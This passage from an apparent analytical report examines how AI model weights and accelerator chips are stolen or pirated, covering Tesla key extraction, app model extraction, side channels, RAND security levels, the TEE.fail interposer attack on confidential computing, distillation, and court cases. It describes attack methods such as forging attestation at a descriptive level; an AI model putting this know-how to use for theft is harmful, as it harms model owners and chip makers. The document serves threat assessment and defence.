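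Tesla encrypts the weights that Hardware 4 cars download, and once decrypted they stay in secure memory beside the neural processor. But the decryption key passes through the memory of another processor on the chip, and the researchers listed it among the things an attacker who controls the startup can extract. They warned of a threat to Tesla's software "and especially weights". The chip's root keys seemed to be safe. The researchers recommended handling keys in dedicated hardware slots wherever possible, so that the keys never appear in ordinary memory.

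This route has a big advantage over BarraCUDA. An attacker with the right key and the encrypted file gets an exact copy of every weight at once, however large the model is, without needing to know the architecture or choose the inputs. Besides Tesla's own chips, the weakness also affects an NVIDIA chip found in older Autopilot computers and in Mercedes-Benz entertainment systems. Other researchers used voltage disturbances to get past its startup checks and read out decryption keys.

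The concern about crash data was well founded. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked truck in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla said that it did not have key data from the crash. The plaintiffs recovered a chip from the car and hired a hacker to decode it, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*. The hacker, who goes by greentheonly, also helped the Berlin team get hardware. According to the excerpt in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), he found the data within minutes in a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents, where it was marked for deletion. The data became key evidence in a $243 million verdict. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that Tesla then asked the court to throw out the verdict.

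Legally, this was nothing like theft, but a data thief would use the same method on a salvaged car, and it required no attack on the neural network. It also shows that stored data can be worth far more to someone looking for it than it costs to extract.

### The case for doubting all this

An attacker may not need a probe, because many models on consumer devices are files inside an app. A review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues describes a survey of more than 200,000 Android apps that extracted 16,500 models. The survey also found that reading models from memory or through side channels worked on a test bench but often failed on real apps. An automated tool called DeMistify reused the models in 1,250 of the 1,511 popular apps it was tested on. It does this partly by making the app itself load and run the model, which can get round licence checks. The review concludes that encryption and code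 obfuscation are not enough to stop it.

Developers often compile a model into a form that is hard to read, but this also gives little protection. One tool in the review converted 92.6% of 244 compiled models from real apps back into a form that an attacker can study and modify. Side-channel attacks don't always require a laboratory. On one mobile GPU, researchers recovered model architectures from the software's own timing records, with 100% accuracy under fixed settings.

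The owner of a device, such as a camera, can also query its model without limit, whereas a cloud provider can cap the number of queries or block a suspicious account. Unlimited querying suits distillation, which is simpler than measuring bit flips in a register.

BarraCUDA requires the attacker to know the model's architecture and inputs and to have a second board for practice. TPUXtract requires the attacker to be able to load their own models onto the device and to know which software it runs. A locked product with its own firmware may prevent both. Nearly all the networks that TPUXtract identified were well-known designs, so a real attacker might have guessed many of them from the product's specifications.

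### How well the protections hold

This argument is very strong for phone apps but weaker for products whose makers protect a valuable model, because the easy software routes may be closed. On Hardware 4, for example, copying the file yields only encrypted weights. As with the invented company in the previous section, an attacker who can't use the easy route has more reason to consider a harder one.

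Much recent research on defences pushes attackers towards physical attacks. A popular approach splits the model, keeping the most sensitive part inside a trusted execution environment and running the rest on the ordinary processor. For instance, in a 2025 design called TSQP, the ordinary processor holds the weights only as small integers. The factors that convert them back to their true size stay in the protected area, so a thief who copies the exposed part gets an incomplete model. This is a sensible defence against software theft, but a physical attack that breaks the device's startup checks, as on Tesla's computer, may also break the protected area or expose its keys.

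Protection against the physical attacks themselves is less advanced. Horváth and colleagues suggested shuffling the order of the multiplications or masking the numbers with random values, though this would slow computation, and concluded that protecting sensitive applications on these GPUs remains an open problem. Kurian and colleagues proposed adding dummy operations to blur the boundaries between layers. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) aims to retrofit side-channel protection to Edge TPUs already built into products. Devices stay in use for years, and a maker can't fix a flaw in a chip's permanent startup code with an ordinary update.

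The sceptic's point about assumptions is sound today but may become weaker. The number of traces needed for an 8-bit weight has fallen from an average of 300,000 in BarraCUDA to about 100,000 in Kraken, even though Kraken attacked harder circuits. When Kraken combined three signals from the same trace, it found one weight after little more than 10,000 traces. The trend towards weights with fewer bits also helps the attacker, since a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. The attacker still needs to know the architecture, and none of these experiments has yet extracted a whole commercial model through its emissions.

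### How likely it is in practice

Model theft from ordinary consumer apps is very plausible, but through software rather than physical attacks. The software tools work on most of the apps researchers have tried and cost almost nothing per copy. An attacker would have no good reason to spend $50,000 measuring a phone's emissions to get a model that is stored in the app's files.

Cars, robots and other expensive products are a better target. The models are worth millions, the makers encrypt them, and anyone can buy the hardware, new or from a scrapyard. A competitor or a state with a good laboratory could plausibly try to extract the keys, and the Tesla work suggests that a small team can make substantial progress. Reading millions of weights one by one through a probe is much less likely, except for a small network or a LoRA adaptation of a published model. So far, the people who have openly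 broken into Tesla's computers are researchers and an expert working for crash victims. A competitor would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no competitor has done it. But Autopilot's networks would be of limited use to a competitor without the same cameras in the same places.

Industrial products fall in between. The model in a factory inspection camera or a medical scanner may be small enough to extract and hard to replace, because its training data came from a few customers. But the maker usually knows who those customers are and can bind them by contract, so a buyer who steals the model risks a lawsuit and the loss of technical support. The risk of model theft is probably greater once the device has been resold, stolen or sent to a repair shop.

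Theft of stored data is the most plausible form of this goal across all these products. The thief needs a discarded device, weak protection on its storage and somebody who cares about what it recorded. The theft doesn't require a working model, a rival business or, in many cases, any attack on the accelerator.

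## Stealing models from data centres

Researchers bought Jetson boards and Tesla's Autopilot computers and took them home, but a thief can't do that with servers in someone else's data centre. The thief has to get past the guards or have permission to enter. The reward is far larger, though, because the most capable models run in data centres.

### What the weights are worth

A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND (2024), describes a frontier model's weights as the developer's crown jewels because they combine the results of expensive computing, large collections of data and unpublished methods. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

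A thief who has the weights still needs the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. The thief also needs computing power to run the model. RAND estimated that this costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. A thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The owner loses all control over the copy, since nobody monitors how the thief uses it.

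The size of a model's weights makes them harder to steal. An engineer can memorise an architecture, but the weights take up terabytes. RAND suggests that laboratories facing capable states install hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. With a cap of one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to leak over the network. But a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the cap makes physical theft relatively more attractive. RAND also suggests that these laboratories ban devices near the machines.

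While a model serves customers, its weights stay in the accelerators' memory. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that they are usually stored in large unbroken blocks and read in a predictable order, which gives an attacker a stable target. The paper suggests that someone with physical access could intercept transfers between the host and the GPU, or attach instruments to the accelerator to read its memory directly. Intercepting the transfers is probably easier, because HBM has no external wiring to probe.

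### Who could get to the machines

The host is best placed to steal a model, because it controls both the building and the operating system. The risk from the host depends on where the model is. RAND considers five settings: training, research, use inside the laboratory, public service over the internet, and deployment at another organisation that runs the model independently. The weights are most exposed in the last setting, where the developer probably has no staff to watch the machines.

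Insiders have part of the host's access. A technician may have physical access to the servers but no passwords to them, and an engineer may have permission to use the weights from another site. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

A supplier can act before the machine arrives. Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, designed a hardware Trojan for devices that have both an AI accelerator and a Wi-Fi transmitter. The Trojan hides one byte of the weights in each frame, or packet, that the device sends, and an attacker within Wi-Fi range collects the bytes. For a model with N weights of p bits each, this takes

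frames = N × p / 8

The largest model the researchers tested leaked within two hours over a good connection, and the Trojan added only about 1% to the logic on the test chip. That chip had no room for an accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside. The method would not work on a frontier model. Leaking a terabyte would take a trillion frames, or more than three years even at 10,000 frames per second, and servers in data centres have little need for Wi-Fi anyway. A supplier trying to steal frontier weights would need a faster channel, such as the data centre's own network, where the owner may be monitoring for large transfers.

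A state that controls the site can order the host to cooperate, and then it only has to hide the theft from the model's owner. Most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes foreign spies working in secret, but RAND also warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home.

### RAND's security levels and their successors

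RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each class has a matching security level, which a system reaches if it can probably stop attackers of that class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical protection it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Whatever a cloud provider's data centre already has |
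| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Guards, authorised entry only, a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and planted devices |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | More guards, a log of all access, no devices near the machines |

The highest level, SL5, is for top-priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world.

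RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Seven involve unauthorised physical access, from planting a portable device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. RAND lists side channels, wiretaps and compromised suppliers separately. The experts it asked mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on physical access and suppliers, and side channels were among the routes they disagreed about most.

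RAND thinks its estimates may well be too low. Many national security experts told its researchers that most attacks by the best-resourced states never become public. Such a state can also reuse equipment and skills it has already paid for, so one more attack costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer. In the plausibility formula, C may therefore be small for such a state even when the attack looks expensive from outside.

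*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scheme to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. These insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and the paper identifies 44 ways to steal them. Experts consulted for the paper rated human intelligence, such as bribing or recruiting staff, as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. A spy who wants to know how a laboratory trains its models therefore has little reason to attack an accelerator physically. Stealing the model's weights is a better reason to do so, and the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

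Another RAND study examines how to get developers to adopt security standards at all, using lessons from the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. At SL4, the 2024 scheme recommended confidential computing, where available, to protect weights in use. A year later, researchers showed that someone with access to the server could defeat it cheaply. This recommendation is now the weakest part of the scheme, and neither of the scheme's two successors removes it.

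### TEE.fail

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 weakened the case for relying on confidential computing to protect against a dishonest host. All three place an interposer between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which uses a device that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, cost under $1,000 and extracted the attestation key of Intel's SGX technology, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. In October, researchers from the same two universities followed it with TEE.fail, the first attack of this kind on servers with DDR5 memory.

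TEE.fail requires the attacker to install the interposer on the server and control its operating system. A host already has that control, but a burglar or a maintenance technician would probably struggle to get it. Chuang and colleagues kept the equipment under $1,000 by buying second-hand parts and outdated instruments, and they assembled the interposer with only tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They conclude that a hobbyist could do the same.

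The attack works because the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Suppose a program stores "yes" at some address, then "no", then "yes" again. Someone watching the memory can't read either word, but can see that the program has returned to its original answer. The researchers worked out secret keys from clues like this. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's earlier technology for personal computers resisted such attacks by varying the encryption with every write. But it protected at most 512 megabytes, whereas Intel wanted its servers to protect up to a terabyte.

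The researchers could use the Intel attestation key they extracted to sign false statements for any processor. They also extracted signing keys from a protected program on an AMD Zen 5 server. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the host's software, but it did not protect against a device on the memory bus.

To get past NVIDIA's check, they needed valid statements about both the main processor and the GPU. They forged the first and passed off a genuine NVIDIA statement from a different computer as the second. This worked with two existing applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model.

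A model owner who relied on the check would send the weights to a machine where the host could read them, although no model was stolen in the experiment. Stealing a larger model this way would take no more effort, whereas a thief who reads weights through a chip's emissions has to do more work for a larger model. Because one stolen key can make any processor pass the check, a dishonest host might have to open only one server. The host could read customers' prompts in the same way.

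An attacker may not need the attestation key. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights from patterns in encrypted memory. Chip makers have since tried to hide those patterns from the host's software, but an attacker with an interposer can see them again.

### Whether the host counts as an enemy

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that such attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption. The encryption offers limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection if that person alters the data or replays old data. Intel had published these limits in 2021, and it declined to register the attacks in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel and AMD took the same position on TEE.fail.

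The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, replied that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". He argues that the technology is valuable because it lets one company run the chip, another secure it and the customer control the data. Much of that separation is lost if the data is safe only while the company running the chip behaves well.

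Chuang and colleagues point out that vendors assume the chips sit in a data centre whose operator keeps intruders out, while many customers choose confidential computing precisely to avoid trusting the operator. One example is BuilderNet, which is part of the Ethereum cryptocurrency system and handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest BuilderNet operator could extract secrets and profit from them undetected. In some networks, anyone can contribute a machine from anywhere, as long as it passes attestation.

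The vendors did document these limits, and a customer who read Intel's 2021 paper had fair warning. But the product is meant to hide data from the host, and the critics are right that this protection is worth much less if it covers the host's software but not staff who tamper with the hardware. NVIDIA's position is more awkward than Intel's because its stated goals include protection against interposers.

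In practice, both sides give customers similar advice. Intel says customers should know how well the machines they trust are physically protected. Phala (2025), a cloud company whose software the researchers had attacked, conceded that attestation does not prove where a customer's work runs, but insisted that its own customers remained fully protected. Chuang and colleagues report that some networks now verify a machine's location or accept only processors on an approved list.

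Location checks help against a stranger posing as a reputable data centre, but not if the reputable data centre is itself dishonest or its government can send people inside. Intel also points to an optional mode on recent processors that detects tampering with memory. This mode can make attacks like Battering RAM harder, but it isn't designed to stop a device that only observes memory traffic, such as the one in TEE.fail.

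### Hacking, insiders and distillation

No theft of a frontier model's weights through hardware has been publicly confirmed. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. In both cases, the developer had already given the weights to people outside the company, and nobody had to attack a chip. Since most state operations stay secret, this record can't rule out physical theft, but it suggests that there are easier ways to get a model.

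Hackers have a great advantage over physical thieves because they can work remotely. RAND notes that Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security. A hacker who gains an administrator's permissions can copy the weights in their original form, as a physical thief would. States combine hacking with physical attacks. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of physical and digital implants.

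A well-placed insider may be able to steal a model without hacking skills or an interposer. At SL3, RAND recommends reducing the number of people who can reach the weights and making even authorised staff work through software that resists copying. Like the SL4 laboratory's cap on data leaving the network, these measures may redirect an attacker towards the hardware. A technician who can't copy the weights through software might consider taking a drive, but would also need the key if the drive is encrypted.

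Distillation requires no physical access to a data centre. In September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA) warned that six AI firms based in China had used it to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). American AI companies have also warned the authorities about it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct campaigns may be fairly simple to stop, but that it is harder to stop firms from buying other people's conversations with a model. China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

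The economics favour distillation. RAND's estimate of running costs implies that producing ten billion tokens of answers costs less than $50,000. Customers pay more than the running cost, but even at fifty times that rate the bill would be less than $2.5 million, a small fraction of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The distiller also needs a reasonably good model and the chips to train it. The experts RAND asked about distillation and other AI-specific attacks agreed mainly that nobody knew how feasible these attacks were, but the warning from the US agencies removes much of that doubt.

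A distilled copy, which is trained on another model's answers, is less faithful than stolen weights. A laboratory can also keep its best model for internal use, so that outsiders have no answers to train on. An attacker who wants that model must get it by hacking, through an insider or from the hardware. A company that has the weights can also distil from them as much as it likes, without the risk of having its account blocked.

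### When a free model is nearly as good

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, trail the most capable models by some months. RAND points out that guarding copies of a model has no value once its weights are public. A free model also lowers the value of stealing a better one, because the thief gains only the better model's advantage over the free one, and only until free models catch up.

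A rough formula for the gain is

G = v × (T − d)

Here v is the stolen model's extra value per month over the best free one, T is the frontier's lead in months, and d is the number of months the thief needs to get the stolen model working. Suppose the extra value is $20 million a month, the lead is nine months and the thief needs three. The gain is $120 million. If the lead shrinks to six months, the gain halves to $60 million, and if it shrinks to three, there is no gain. These figures are invented, but they show why a shorter lead removes a larger share of the gain from a slow physical operation than from a quick hack.

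Better algorithms also reduce the gain from stealing a model, so a would-be thief might prefer to wait and train its own. If the computing power needed for a given performance still halves every eight months, a rival with the improved algorithms could match a model that cost $200 million to train using about $50 million worth of computing 16 months later.

The formula suits a company that wants to sell a service, but is less suitable for a state that wants a particular dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, before anyone else has it. For such a state, a lead of a few months may be decisive, and v has no market price. The formula also leaves out what a laboratory could learn from the stolen weights about training its own next model. A developer already close behind could probably use this knowledge better than most, and might overtake the victim.

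### Tenants, laboratories and weights held abroad

A large cloud provider is unlikely to use a physical attack to steal an ordinary customer's model. The equipment is cheap and, according to KU Leuven, an attack like Battering RAM leaves no trace. But a former employee could reveal the theft, which would put the provider's whole business at risk, and few customers' models are worth that. The risk is greater with small or anonymous hosts, especially in networks that anyone can join. They have little reputation to lose, and the customer may have only attestation to rely on. Their most likely target is probably data such as prompts, passwords or cryptocurrency keys, which a thief can use without running a model.

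A frontier laboratory has far more to lose, and a hostile state has reason to spend heavily on stealing its models. The state would probably start with hacking or recruiting staff, since both can deliver an exact copy without anyone carrying equipment into a guarded hall. Physical access could form part of such an operation, for example if a recruited technician plants a device or removes a drive. It becomes more likely as laboratories approach RAND's higher security levels, where hacking is harder. TEE.fail matters less to a laboratory that controls its own building, because confidential computing is only one of several barriers there, and the attacker must also get the interposer past the guards and the ban on devices.

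Physical theft is most plausible when the weights are held abroad. A local government that wants the model can order the host to open a server, and guards and cameras will not stop it. The model's owner would be relying mainly on confidential computing, whose makers say it does not cover this case. The government would still weigh the damage to its country's reputation as a place to host data, and might decide against the theft if a free model is only a few months behind. But an owner can't count on that if the model is well ahead of the free ones, so the surest protection is to keep its weights out of the country.

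## Copying models and chips to sell or compete

A company that steals a model usually wants to make money from it, while a state may keep it for its own use. Intellectual property (IP) piracy means commercially exploiting someone else's protected design without permission. The pirate may sell copies, build them into a product or run a rival service on them. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) considers a business competitor who reads a model off an edge device's memory bus, and distinguishes this from stealing the model in order to fool it.

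A theft counts as piracy if copies reach the market, because the owner then loses exclusivity as well as secrecy. The EU Trade Secrets Directive, as published by EU Monitor, makes a similar distinction. Anyone who unlawfully acquires a secret is an infringer, but "infringing goods" are those whose design, production or marketing significantly benefits from that secret.

Private use can be a borderline case of piracy. Suppose a factory runs a stolen inspection model on its own production line instead of buying a licence. The factory sells no copies, but the owner loses a sale, so it makes sense to call this piracy. A student who copies the same model to see how it works costs the owner nothing unless the copy spreads.

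### What there is to copy

A trained model is the easiest target to exploit because each further copy costs almost nothing and the model can often run on different hardware. A pirate who has a camera's model, for example, may not need the camera maker's chip.

Attackers can also copy the circuit design that runs the model. Chip companies often buy ready-made blocks of circuitry, called IP cores, and a dishonest customer can put a core into more products than it has paid for. A pirate who gets an FPGA's unencrypted bitstream can load the core and the network onto another FPGA of the same type without understanding either.

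The accelerator chip is much harder to copy. The pirate needs its layout, which is the pattern of transistors and wires on every layer, and a factory that can print that pattern. The chip is also of little use without compatible memory and software.

### Cloning, overproduction, counterfeiting and reverse engineering

| Form | What the pirate does | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Makes a working duplicate of a model, bitstream or chip | One product, or the design files | Small for a model or bitstream, huge for an advanced chip |
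| Overproduction | Makes more chips than the designer ordered and sells the rest | The factory and the designer's masks | Materials and factory time |
| Counterfeiting and relabelling | Sells a chip under a false name, model number or condition | A supply of old or cheap chips | Cleaning, printing and packaging |
| Reverse engineering | Works out a chip's circuits from images of its layers | A few chips and a laboratory | Microscopes and skilled labour |

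Tajik and Ganji expect a thief who clones a model to make counterfeits with it. Cloning doesn't always lead to counterfeiting, since a pirate can sell a clone openly under a new brand.

Overproduction, in which a chip factory makes extra chips and sells them itself, doesn't require extracting anything from a finished chip. The factory prints each layer using a mask, which works like a stencil. Once the designer has paid for the masks, the factory can use them to print more chips than were ordered. The extra chips are physically identical to the authorised ones, so testing won't expose them. Designers can respond by making chips that stay locked until they issue a code for each one. They can also give testing or packaging to another company, but that company then has access to the chips too. Potluri and Koushanfar note in *SoK: Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*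 that test contractors may be able to extract models through scan chains, the circuits that let testers read a chip's internal state.

A relabeller can print a newer model number on an old GPU and sell it without copying any design, because the original company made the chip. Relabelling exploits the company's name, so it is piracy only in a loose sense, but it can still reduce the company's sales.

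Reverse engineering starts with a chip that anyone can buy. A laboratory opens the package, strips the layers one at a time and photographs each. Software then joins the images and traces the circuit to produce a netlist, which lists the components and how they connect. The netlist doesn't include the materials, temperatures and timings of the factory's hundreds of manufacturing steps. The images also don't show any weights that the chip loads from outside memory when it starts. A large accelerator has tens of billions of transistors or more, so studying a few interesting blocks is more realistic than studying the whole chip.

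### Studying a rival's chip is usually legal

American law gives the owner of a chip's "mask work", the three-dimensional pattern of its layers, ten years of exclusive rights over it. According to the US Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, nobody else may reproduce the pattern, or import or distribute chips that contain it. But the protection doesn't cover the ideas behind the chip, and anyone may reproduce the pattern to teach, analyse or evaluate the circuitry. They may then use what they learn in an original layout of their own, including one they intend to sell.

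EU law grants a comparable right over a chip's "topography". Article 5 of the EU directive, published by IPPT, also permits reproducing the topography for analysis, evaluation or teaching.

A rival that buys an accelerator, studies it and designs its own chip is therefore not a pirate. The original company has lost some secrecy, but it still controls who may sell its layout. If the rival copies the layout into its product, that is piracy, even if it bought the chip honestly. (Patents can protect some of the ideas as well, so lawful study doesn't guarantee that the resulting product is legal.)

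US trade-secret law also allows reverse engineering. Under the US Code's *Definitions* (2021), a trade secret must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. Theft, bribery and breach of a duty of secrecy are improper ways to get it, but reverse engineering and independent derivation are not. Congress added that exclusion in 2016. An older US Department of Justice manual had described reverse engineering as a legal way to discover a secret, but noted that the Economic Espionage Act did not expressly address the practice.

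Article 3 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits people to study, disassemble or test a product that is publicly available. They may do the same with a product lawfully in their possession, provided that no valid legal duty limits what information they may acquire. A contract can create such a duty, so a machine supplied to a few customers under strict terms may be better protected than a camera on sale in a shop.

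Chip-layout and trade-secret laws are poorly suited to protecting AI models. The EU's protection for chip layouts doesn't cover "encoded information" embodied in the chip, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, and that probably includes stored weights. Trade-secret law can protect weights, but its exceptions may protect someone who extracts them from a device they own. Contracts, copyright and laws against breaking digital locks may still prohibit this.

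The American chip law is also lenient towards unwitting buyers of pirated chips. They owe nothing for chips they import or resell before learning of the piracy, and only a reasonable royalty on those they sell afterwards. The owner can sue the pirate for the owner's losses and the pirate's profits, or instead choose damages set by the court. Those damages are capped at $250,000 for each mask work, far less than an advanced chip costs to design.

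### When the copy contains different numbers

A copied model may behave like the original without sharing any of its weights. The pirate may have disguised stolen weights by rescaling them, as in the earlier example of a neuron whose weights double while the next layer's halve. A simple comparison would find no matching numbers, but the ratios between them would reveal the theft. Selling the result is clearly piracy.

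A copier can also use distillation, which means training a model on the original's answers without stealing its weights. Whether this is legal depends heavily on how the copier got the answers and what they had agreed to. Economically, distillation has much in common with piracy, because the copier avoids part of the development cost and may take the owner's customers. It is reasonable to count it as piracy when the copier breaks the terms of a licence to build a competing product. But owners don't have a monopoly on a model's behaviour, so it is ordinary competition if a rival trains a model on its own data and it happens to perform equally well.

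The difference can be hard to prove. Two good models will agree on most easy inputs, so shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. If both models mistake the same unusual van for a bus, and make the same mistakes on hundreds of other odd cases, the owner has grounds for suspicion. But the models might also share these mistakes because both companies trained on the same flawed public data.

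### What the prosecutions involved

The best-documented accelerator case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded over two thousand pages of confidential information to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's TPU chips, its GPU systems and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding was founding a company in China and told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

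A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade-secret theft in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would, according to Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood. He was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

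Ding's plans suggest that he intended piracy, but he may never have carried them out. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyer's argument that "he apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did". If so, Google's information was no longer secret, but Google still had exclusive use of it.

In February 2026, American prosecutors charged two former Google employees and the husband of one of them with stealing trade secrets. The charges have not been proved. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) identifies the target as Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones. The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* alleges that the employees sent hundreds of files to an outside messaging platform.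 After Google cut off one engineer's access, she and her husband allegedly photographed hundreds of screens. Some of the files concerned processor security, which could help someone plan a different attack.

In one South Korean case, stolen information apparently reached production. *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (Yang, 2025) reports that a departing Samsung researcher wrote out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Prosecutors say CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, used the notes to reconstruct the process, adapted it to its own equipment and began production in 2023. They also say this gave CXMT a basis for developing HBM, the memory used by the largest accelerators. A court later sentenced one former Samsung researcher to seven years in prison (Reuters, *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, 2026). In a separate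 case, *Ex-SK Hynix employee charged in South Korea for leaking chip tech* (Tsai and Chen) reports allegations that a former SK Hynix employee leaked chip-packaging techniques while trying to move to Huawei's chip subsidiary.

A Taiwanese court imposed the longest sentence on a man who left the chipmaker TSMC for one of its equipment suppliers, then used former colleagues to get TSMC's secrets (Lai and Chan, 2026, *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*). He photographed and copied them to help his new employer sell more equipment to TSMC. This was theft but hardly piracy, since the aim was not to make TSMC's chips.

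All five cases involve employees or former employees, and none involves a physical attack on a chip. Most used simple methods such as copying files, photographing a screen or taking notes. TechSpot mentions another engineer who carried papers out of SK Hynix in shopping bags. Defence technology can leak in the same way. The US Department of Justice describes an engineer who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company working on missile detection.

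However, the count doesn't show that physical methods are rare. A company that buys a rival's accelerator and photographs its layers has usually committed no crime, so no prosecutor will announce it. Companies also have little reason to publicise what they learn this way. The cases are better evidence of which secrets people want. In them, people took system software, packaging methods and manufacturing recipes, much of which wouldn't appear in a photograph of a finished chip.

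### Fake graphics cards and smuggled originals

Counterfeiters have mostly targeted the cheaper end of the market. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese authorities once seized over 40,000 fake Nvidia GPUs that sellers had relabelled as newer models. PC Gamer's *Million dollar GPU counterfeiting ring busted by Chinese police* describes a gang that cleaned and repackaged GPUs used for cryptocurrency mining and sold them as new. Police arrested 22 people. The fraud works because a used GPU runs well enough to satisfy a customer for a while, and ordinary customers rarely inspect the chip.

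There is little sign of a similar trade in fake data-centre accelerators. A buyer who spends millions of dollars will run the chips straight away, and an older chip with a new label can't deliver the expected speed or memory. The big seizures have been of genuine products. In Operation Gatekeeper, the US Department of Justice seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash from an alleged smuggling network. In another case, prosecutors said a fake property company in Florida had shipped 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China (Fortune, 2026).

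According to The Wire China, investigators allege that warehouse workers did the opposite of counterfeiting by putting a made-up company's name on real Nvidia chips to hide where they came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* (2026) attributes the demand to the lack of any competitor to Nvidia's chips for training. People who can't legally buy the originals still prefer smuggling them to cloning them, which suggests that cloning is too slow or too difficult.

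### Whether a copied design is useless without the factory

Sceptics of chip piracy argue that the design of an advanced accelerator is useless to anyone who can't manufacture it. Very few factories can print such small features, and a layout drawn for one factory's process won't work unchanged in another's. The pirate would have to redesign much of the chip, find a supply of HBM and package it with the chip. By then the original company would probably be selling a better chip.

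A break-even calculation shows how much this matters. If F is the fixed cost of making the copy, s the selling price and c the cost of producing each unit, the number of units the pirate must sell is

n = F / (s − c)

In a hypothetical example, a pirate clones an industrial camera built around an FPGA. Extracting the bitstream and copying the circuit board costs $60,000, and each clone costs $250 to make and sells for $400, so the pirate breaks even after selling 400 cameras. If adapting a stolen accelerator design to another factory costs $600 million, and each chip earns $10,000 more than it costs to make, the pirate has to sell 60,000 chips to break even. The pirate has to sell them before the design is out of date, to customers who may doubt that the original maker's software will keep working on them.

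The CXMT case partly supports the sceptics. According to the prosecutors, the thieves wanted the manufacturing process, and CXMT still had to adjust and validate it on its own machines. But CXMT had a factory, and a stolen process can save such a company years of experiments. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won developing the technology, and prosecutors put the losses to Samsung and other companies at at least tens of trillions of won. DIGITIMES also reports that CXMT's teams reverse-engineered Samsung's designs, so study of the product and leaks from employees may have complemented each other. Memory is a particularly good product to imitate because it follows common standards and customers can switch suppliers fairly easily.

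The argument doesn't apply to overproduction. The factory already has the masks and a working process, so F is close to zero and even a small number of extra chips would be profitable. A leading factory holds back because it would lose business if its customers found out. The risk is higher with a small contractor making older chips for a customer that rarely checks. Large accelerators are somewhat better protected because the factory would also need someone to supply the HBM and, in many cases, someone to package the chips.

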